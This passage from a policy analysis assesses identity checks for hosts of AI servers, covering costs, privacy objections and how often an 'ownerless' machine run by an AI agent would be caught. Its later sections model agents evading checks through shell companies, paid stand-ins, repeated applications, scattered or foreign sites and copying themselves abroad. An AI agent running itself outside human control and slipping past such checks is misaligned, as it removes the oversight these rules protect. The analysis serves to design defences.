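Witnesses told the committee that the most serious attackers, such as those working for governments, were the most likely to get past a check, by appearing to be American or by breaking into someone else's account. They expected identity checks to increase demand for stolen identities and some attackers to move to uncooperative providers abroad. According to the cybersecurity news site The Record, the committee also warned that the requirement could substantially benefit Chinese cloud providers.

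NSTAC based this conclusion on testimony and had seen no rigorous study of the trade-offs. One government witness had no data on whether the requirement would be useful. Many of the executives on the committee ran companies that would have had to pay for the checks. The lack of data also weakens the case for the requirement, since the Commerce Department had no measurements showing that identification would help.

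The argument also applies less well to purchased hardware than to rented accounts, because the owner of a colocated AI server cannot move it abroad as quickly as an attacker can open another cloud account. A paid stand-in or a shell company with a real registration would still pass identification checks.

NSTAC also found no fast and accurate way to tell foreign abusers from domestic ones, which is a more serious problem for the American texts. It warned that rules aimed only at foreigners would give attackers more reason to look American. An ownerless machine may not even need a false identity, because if a small firm in Ohio folds and an agent keeps paying its bills, the customer on record is a real American company.

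ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, argues in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that malicious customers will use shell companies, stolen payment details and verified accounts bought from others, so anyone designing a check should assume that its targets will adapt to it. Hosting providers therefore have reason to check more than once, and to contact a person instead of collecting another document.

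Privacy groups raised separate concerns. *Department of Commerce "Know Your AI Customer Rule" Must Protect Privacy*, from the digital-rights organisation CDT, points out that providers could tell foreign customers from American ones only by demanding information from both. CDT also argued that the proposal's AI-training reports would make providers disclose subscriber details that the US Stored Communications Act protects unless the government has a subpoena or similar order. A facility that supplies only space and power may not fall under that Act, because it handles no communications, but it would still store identity documents that thieves might want to steal.

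### What a check costs

BIS estimated that checking one new customer would take an operations manager about 20 minutes. At $118 an hour, including benefits and overheads, that comes to $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members include data centres and web hosts, called this estimate far too low and cited a survey of banks in which each customer review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days.

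The $39 excludes most of what BIS expected providers to spend. In its low estimate, a provider with 100 new foreign customers a year would spend $3,894 on the checks, $4,872 on updating its programme and $1,729 on certifying it. That comes to $10,495 a year, or $105 per new customer. Updating and certifying cost the same regardless of the number of customers, so a small provider with ten would pay about $699 per new customer. Every provider would also pay a one-time cost of $11,246 to set up the programme, including the time to read the rule.

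Bank reviews are a poor guide to the cost of an identity check. A bank also has to ask where a customer's money comes from, judge how the account is likely to be used, and look for money laundering afterwards. NSTAC noted that people expect to open a cloud account much faster than a bank account, and found no data to compare the two industries properly. The survey's publisher, Fenergo, sells compliance software to banks, which gives it a reason to emphasise how much the reviews cost.

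The survey's figures are also hard to reconcile. Nearly all the banks had 500 to 3,000 staff working on customer checks, and most completed 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. At the midpoints of both ranges, with staff working 160 hours a month, each review would take about 93 staff hours. That would cost $11,000 at BIS's hourly rate, more than twice the survey's maximum. The staff probably did a lot of other work or earned much less than BIS's rate, and either explanation makes the survey less useful for pricing a host's check.

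The cost matters most in relation to what the customer pays. One colocated H100 server costs about $49,400 a year to house and power:

| Estimate | Cost per customer | Share of one year's bill |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, check only | $39 | 0.1% |
| BIS, with yearly paperwork, 100 new customers | $105 | 0.2% |
| BIS, with yearly paperwork, ten new customers | $699 | 1.4% |
| Bank survey, lowest | $500 | 1.0% |
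| Bank survey, highest | $4,500 | 9.1% |

This customer could afford even a fairly expensive bank review at $4,500. The same review would be unreasonable for someone who pays $50 a month to house a small server, because it would equal seven and a half years' rent. The coalition's objection is therefore sound against a rule that covers every web host, but much weaker against one that covers only AI servers.

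The coalition also reported one member's estimate that a smaller company could need a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to build the checks into its sign-up system. The estimate applies to hosts that sell online without human involvement. A colocation company already has a salesperson who negotiates the contract and could do the checks by hand.

The number of companies that would have to comply is even less certain. BIS estimated between 25 and 1,837. The coalition argued that the definition better matched a census category with more than 17,000 entities and was vague enough to include blogging platforms. A rule that applied only to providers housing AI servers would avoid much of that uncertainty.

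### Wording that would cover an ownerless machine

A legislator could close the colocation gap by applying the identification duty to anyone who houses, powers or connects a computer for another person, regardless of who owns it. That would cover bare-metal hosts and facilities that supply only space and power, but not a company that runs a server in its own office.

The rule would need a threshold to spare ordinary customers. TPP is a convenient unit because export law already uses it and a facility can work it out from the server model. A threshold of 100,000 per customer would include a single eight-H100 server, at about 128,000, and exclude nearly all web servers. Facilities would have to record what hardware arrives, which many do not do now. The rule should also add up a customer's machines across sites, as the November 2026 rule does, so that customers can't avoid it by splitting an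 order.

Identification rules should apply to all customers, whatever their nationality. The coalition argued that providers could not be sure who was foreign without verifying everyone, so a rule covering all customers might cost providers little more than the 2024 proposal would have. But American regulators would probably need a new law to impose one, because the emergency powers behind that proposal concern foreign interests. The coalition argued that BIS was already exceeding those powers by affecting purely domestic transactions.

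A beneficial-owner requirement would not be enough, because an owner may know nothing about the server. The provider should also record a person who knows what the machine is for and can decide to switch it off. Once a year, it should confirm by live call that this person is still there. A half-hour call would cost $59 at BIS's rate. The 2024 proposal included periodic checks that customers' information was still accurate, but left their form and timing to providers. For American customers, these checks would have lapsed along with the other duties.

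For resellers, the simplest wording would make the provider responsible for ensuring that someone had checked the final user, while allowing an independent verification firm to hold the names. This would also address part of CDT's privacy objection. The facility could keep a record that the check was done, and the firm could release the person's details only in response to a legal order.

Providers would also need some protection if they suspended a customer by mistake. NSTAC found that companies have limited legal protection when they act on a false alarm and disrupt a legitimate business, and a provider that feared a lawsuit would be slow to disconnect anyone. To avoid protecting careless providers, the law could shield only those that had followed a set procedure, with written notice, a second appointment and an attempt to reach the company's directors.

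## Comparing these checks with checks on cloud rental

Even under a well-written identification law, some providers would check customers badly, and a customer refused by one provider can apply to another. The value of a check therefore depends partly on how easily a refused customer can try again and how much the customer loses if a provider later shuts the machine off.

### The three arrangements compared

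The entries describe usual practice for a customer who wants one AI server.

| | Cloud rental | Bare-metal hosting | Colocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of sign-up | Minutes to a day | Hours to a few days | Often weeks, plus delivery of the server |
| Human contact | Usually none | Usually none, unless staff review the order | A salesperson, then technicians |
| Physical presence | None | None | Optional at most facilities |
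| What the provider can see | Account, payment, hours of use, sometimes the load on each accelerator | Account, payment, power draw, traffic volume | Account, payment, power draw, deliveries, visits |
| Ease of shutting off | Immediate, through software | Immediate; the host can also take back the machine | Minutes to disconnect, possibly months to remove |
| What the user loses | Unused credit or prepaid fees | Prepaid rent | Use of the server, and the server itself if police seize it or nobody can collect it |

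Bare-metal hosting mostly repeats the cloud check, while colocation may add a physical one. Cloud and bare-metal customers both order online, and both kinds of provider check little more than documents, contact details and payment. Repeating the check is still useful, because without it anyone a cloud provider refused could rent a whole machine instead.

Someone has to deliver and mount a colocated server, so the facility could use that occasion for a physical check, but it has to choose to do so. Guards check only the people who visit, and a customer can avoid visiting by paying technicians to install the server. The facility also currently knows less than some cloud providers about what the machine is doing.

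Under present practice, colocation mainly adds delay and expense, because the customer has to buy a server, wait for it to arrive and usually commit to a year's rent before using it.

### Repeated applications

Nobody has measured how often hosting providers refuse ownerless applicants, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose 80 per cent of facilities check their customers, and those facilities refuse 90 per cent of ownerless applicants. A single application then fails with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

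If the outcomes are independent, the probability that five applications all fail is 0.72⁵, or 0.19, and the probability that ten all fail is 0.04. An applicant that kept trying would need between three and four applications on average to succeed.

Facilities could respond by telling each other which customers they have refused, so that a customer who failed one check would fail them all. They could also add a second check, such as a compulsory visit. The table compares these measures on the assumption that a visit would stop half of the ownerless applicants who passed the first check.

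| Assumption | One application fails | Five all fail | Ten all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of facilities check, independently | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| The same, and they share refusals | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| The same as the first row, and they also require a visit | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| All facilities check, independently | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| All facilities check and share refusals | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
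| The applicant's identity passes every check | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the failures come from facilities that do not check. As long as one in five accepts anyone, sharing refusals or adding a visit at the others makes only a modest difference over ten applications. Sharing refusals helps much more once every facility checks, but only against an applicant that keeps the same identity. If the applicant uses a new name each time, the figures are the same as without sharing.

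The last row is the most troubling. Providers consult the same company registers, and some probably use the same verification contractors, so an identity that satisfies one provider is likely to satisfy the others. Suppose that one ownerless applicant in ten has such an identity and the other nine fail every check. Averaged over all applicants, the results match the second row of the table. But the applicant with that identity gets in at its first attempt, while the other nine can get in only at providers that don't check.

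The difference grows with the number of places an applicant needs. Putting each of the 20 servers from the 2024 exchange in a different facility would take about 71 independent applications at these rates, but only 20 with an identity that always passed. A shared record of acceptances would help, because a small company leasing space for AI servers in 20 buildings would look odd to anyone who could see all the contracts. The independent verification firm suggested earlier for resellers' customers could keep this record.

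Colocation's slower sign-up is less of an obstacle than it appears, because an agent could correspond with ten salespeople at once and would not have to ship a server until one of them had agreed to a contract.

### How long a machine would keep running

As a second example, suppose a machine is already in the facility and has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered each month. The chance that it is still running is 54 per cent after one year (0.95¹²) and 29 per cent after two. On average, such a machine would run for 20 months before being discovered.

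The result depends heavily on the monthly shutdown rate, which nobody knows. At 1 per cent, 89 per cent of the machines would still be running after a year, and at 10 per cent only 28 per cent would be. If an AI server's bills are paid and it attracts no complaints, its rate may well be nearer 1 per cent.

At the rates assumed earlier, searching the provider's records and then holding a video call would catch 72 per cent of ownerless machines. Done once a year, this would leave as many running after 12 months as a 10 per cent chance of discovery each month. It would probably catch fewer in later years, since a stand-in who passed the first call could pass the next.

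Spreading a large installation over many buildings hides its size but creates more places where part of it could be discovered. If 20 servers were in separate facilities, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery per month, the chance of losing none in the first month would be only 36 per cent. A model that needed all 20 servers would stop running if one was lost, until the user found a replacement.

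### What the user loses

In April 2026, a server with eight B300 accelerators, among Nvidia's most powerful, cost about $550,000 in the United States, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. Nebius, a cloud company that specialises in AI, charges $9.50 an hour for each B300 on demand, according to its *AI Cloud pricing*. Renting eight costs $76 an hour, or $55,480 a month.

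| Arrangement | Most the user can lose | Average monthly cost of a 5% risk of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| B300 server, rented a month in advance | $55,480 | $2,774 |
| B300 server, rented six months in advance | $332,880 | $16,644 |
| B300 server, bought | $550,000 | $27,500 |
| GB300 rack with 72 accelerators, bought | $6 million to $6.5 million | $300,000 to $325,000 |

The rack prices come from a source quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*. For rented machines, the table gives the loss if the renter is cut off just after paying. A renter cut off halfway through the period would lose about half as much.

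An owner therefore risks roughly ten times as much as someone who rents by the month. Long prepayment, which Spamhaus suggested for foreign customers, would narrow that gap, since six months' rent is about 60 per cent of the server's price. However, honest customers would also have to pay that much up front.

Owning a server can still be the better choice when the possible loss is large. At a 5 per cent monthly risk, an owner would spend an average of $27,500 a month replacing lost servers. Housing a server might cost $6,000 a month, a little more than the earlier estimate for a B200 server. The total of $33,500 is well below the $55,480 a month for renting on demand. Renting becomes cheaper only when the monthly risk exceeds about 9 per cent, which is close to the risk the yearly procedure would produce. These figures ignore repairs and the cost of borrowing.

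They are also sensitive to the rental price, and the available figures for it disagree. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 an hour on 28 November, above Nebius's price, but the older H100 at $2.95, well below Nebius's $4.50. Advertised and actual prices can also differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in October, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Nebius also offers B300s from $0.99 an hour to customers who accept that it can reclaim the machine, and at that price renting would be far cheaper than buying.

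In China, by contrast, a 5 per cent monthly risk of losing the same B300 server would cost its owner more than renting one, even at ordinary rates. The server cost about $1 million there in April, so the owner would lose $50,000 a month on average. A one-year rental cost up to 190,000 yuan (about $27,000) a month.

The need for capital probably stops more agents than the risk of seizure does. A renter can start with $76 for the first hour, while a buyer needs $550,000 up front. The iLands agents that struggled to earn $20 could have afforded neither. After a shutdown, a renter needs only another hour's fee, but an owner has to raise the whole price again. The Next Web's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026) reports that Nvidia's biggest customers expect increases of that size in many cases from early 2027, which would take the price of a B300 server above $630,000.

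The GPU shortage may also make it hard for renters to replace a machine. On-demand capacity had sold out by early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and the market still looks tight. Nebius raised its B300 price from $7.85 to $9.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Because of the shortage, a seized server has also lost little of its value through age. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found GPUs renting for 9 to 143 per cent more than they would have if their prices had fallen evenly over six years.

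### Moving to offices, homes and other countries

Stricter checks could push some purchased servers out of hosting facilities. A single H100 server, for example, could run in an office with an upgraded circuit. The landlord might notice the noise and heat, and the utility might notice the constant load, but neither would have a particular reason to ask who controlled the machine.

Running the hardware at home is harder because few people have the spare power or could tolerate the fan noise, but smaller machines are on sale. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia’s GB300-powered DGX Station desktop tower listed for nearly $100,000 online* describes one built for a desk. Checks on hosting would not affect such a machine, and only its seller would have a chance to identify the buyer.

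Other countries are a more serious alternative for large installations, because they offer proper data centres. The trade in banned AI servers shows how much enforcement such a market can survive. Nvidia is not allowed to sell the B300 in China, and the price there nearly doubled between late 2025 and April 2026 as American prosecutors pursued smugglers. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that by late November, sellers there were openly offering B300 servers for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price.

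Enforcement therefore made the servers much more expensive without removing them from sale. The higher price would still be an obstacle for an ownerless machine, since the buyer would need several times the capital and could lose all of it. Nvidia told Reuters that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, so repairs would also be harder. However, the trade serves Chinese technology companies with large budgets, so we can't tell from it how many poorer buyers gave up.

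### China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining

China's ban on Bitcoin mining in June 2021 is the closest measured case for studying displacement across borders. Bitcoin miners use specialised machines to compete to add entries to the currency's public ledger, and earn new coins when they succeed. Their combined computing power is called the network's hashrate and is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s).

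China had 75.53 per cent of the world's bitcoin mining in September 2019, when records began (Rauchs 2021, *Geographic shift*). Its share had already fallen sharply before the ban (Rauchs 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*), so the ban did not cause the whole decline. The later figures in the table come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

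| Country | Before the ban | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Roughly 38% | Near zero | 21.11% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.84% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.22% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11% | 4.66% |

The first figure for China is inferred from the 38 per cent fall in the world's hashrate in June 2021, which Rauchs took to match China's share just before the ban. The other figures in that column are for the end of April.

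After China's ban, miners elsewhere, including some who had moved their machines out of the country, soon made up the lost hashrate. The network's total fell to a low of 57.47 EH/s on 27 June and had almost fully recovered by 21 December, at 193.64 EH/s.

China's return is harder to interpret. Its reported share jumped from near zero in August to 22.29 per cent in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. It thinks many had probably kept running and made their connections appear to come from abroad, then grew confident enough to use Chinese relay services again. If so, the August figure for China was too low and some of the reported growth elsewhere did not happen.

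The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains why its data could not settle the matter. A few mining pools, which combine the work of many miners, reported the locations of their members' internet addresses, but these pools covered only 32 to 38 per cent of the world's hashrate, and most had once been based in China. Miners can also disguise their addresses. In August 2021 the data placed 4.68 per cent of mining in Ireland and 4.48 per cent in Germany, where Cambridge's researchers knew of no significant mining.

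The fall in total hashrate is more reliable, because anyone can estimate it from the public ledger without knowing where the machines are. Many Chinese miners clearly switched off in June. Nobody can tell from these data how many then moved abroad, restarted in secret or sold up.

More recent estimates suggest that underground mining in China continued. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's share of global hashrate at 14.1 per cent in late 2025, and Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, put it at 12.2 per cent in mid-2026, or about 115 EH/s. That is nearly three times China's hashrate in January 2022, although the two figures come from series that are not directly comparable. Newer machines also produce more hashrate each, so the number of machines may have grown much less or even fallen. Hashrate Index bases its estimates on pool data, machine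 sales and the spread of mining software, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). Its parent company, Luxor, also sells services to miners.

Kazakhstan's experience suggests that countries that receive displaced machines may not welcome them for long. After power cuts in late 2021, its government raised taxes on mining and began to act against unregistered miners. Kazakhstan had left the top ten by mid-2026.

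### Where AI servers resemble mining machines

AI servers and mining machines can both earn money with little attention from their owners, wherever they have electricity and a modest internet connection. Underground miners in China used off-grid power and small, scattered sites, and one or two AI servers could use similar places. The two industries also increasingly share buildings. According to Philpot, listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other heavy computing.

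Mining tolerates interruption much better than AI hosting does. Luxor's chief operating officer told Philpot that miners can power down instantly when electricity is short, which AI sites cannot yet do. Luxor has an interest in presenting miners as good for the grid, but the claim is plausible for a server with paying users, who would leave if it kept stopping. Such a server therefore cannot run on some of the cheap, irregular power that suits hidden miners.

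Miners also need no customers, because the network pays whoever does the work. An AI agent that sells its services has to find users and receive their money, and either step could expose it. The agent also loses far more if a machine is seized, because a single AI server costs half a million dollars. A mining machine typically costs a few thousand, so a miner can spread the risk of seizure over a hundred of them.

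China banned cryptocurrency mining outright, so every miner had to stop, leave or hide. Hosts that checked their customers would turn away very few people, and honest companies would have no reason to move unless the check became burdensome. Far fewer machines would therefore leave than left China, but ownerless machines would be among the most likely to go.

Chinese miners could pack their machines and negotiate with a landlord in Kazakhstan, but an ownerless server has nobody to pack it. An agent running on one would have to recruit people to move it, or abandon it and copy itself to hardware in another country. The copy might escape, but investigators could still examine the original server in its rack.
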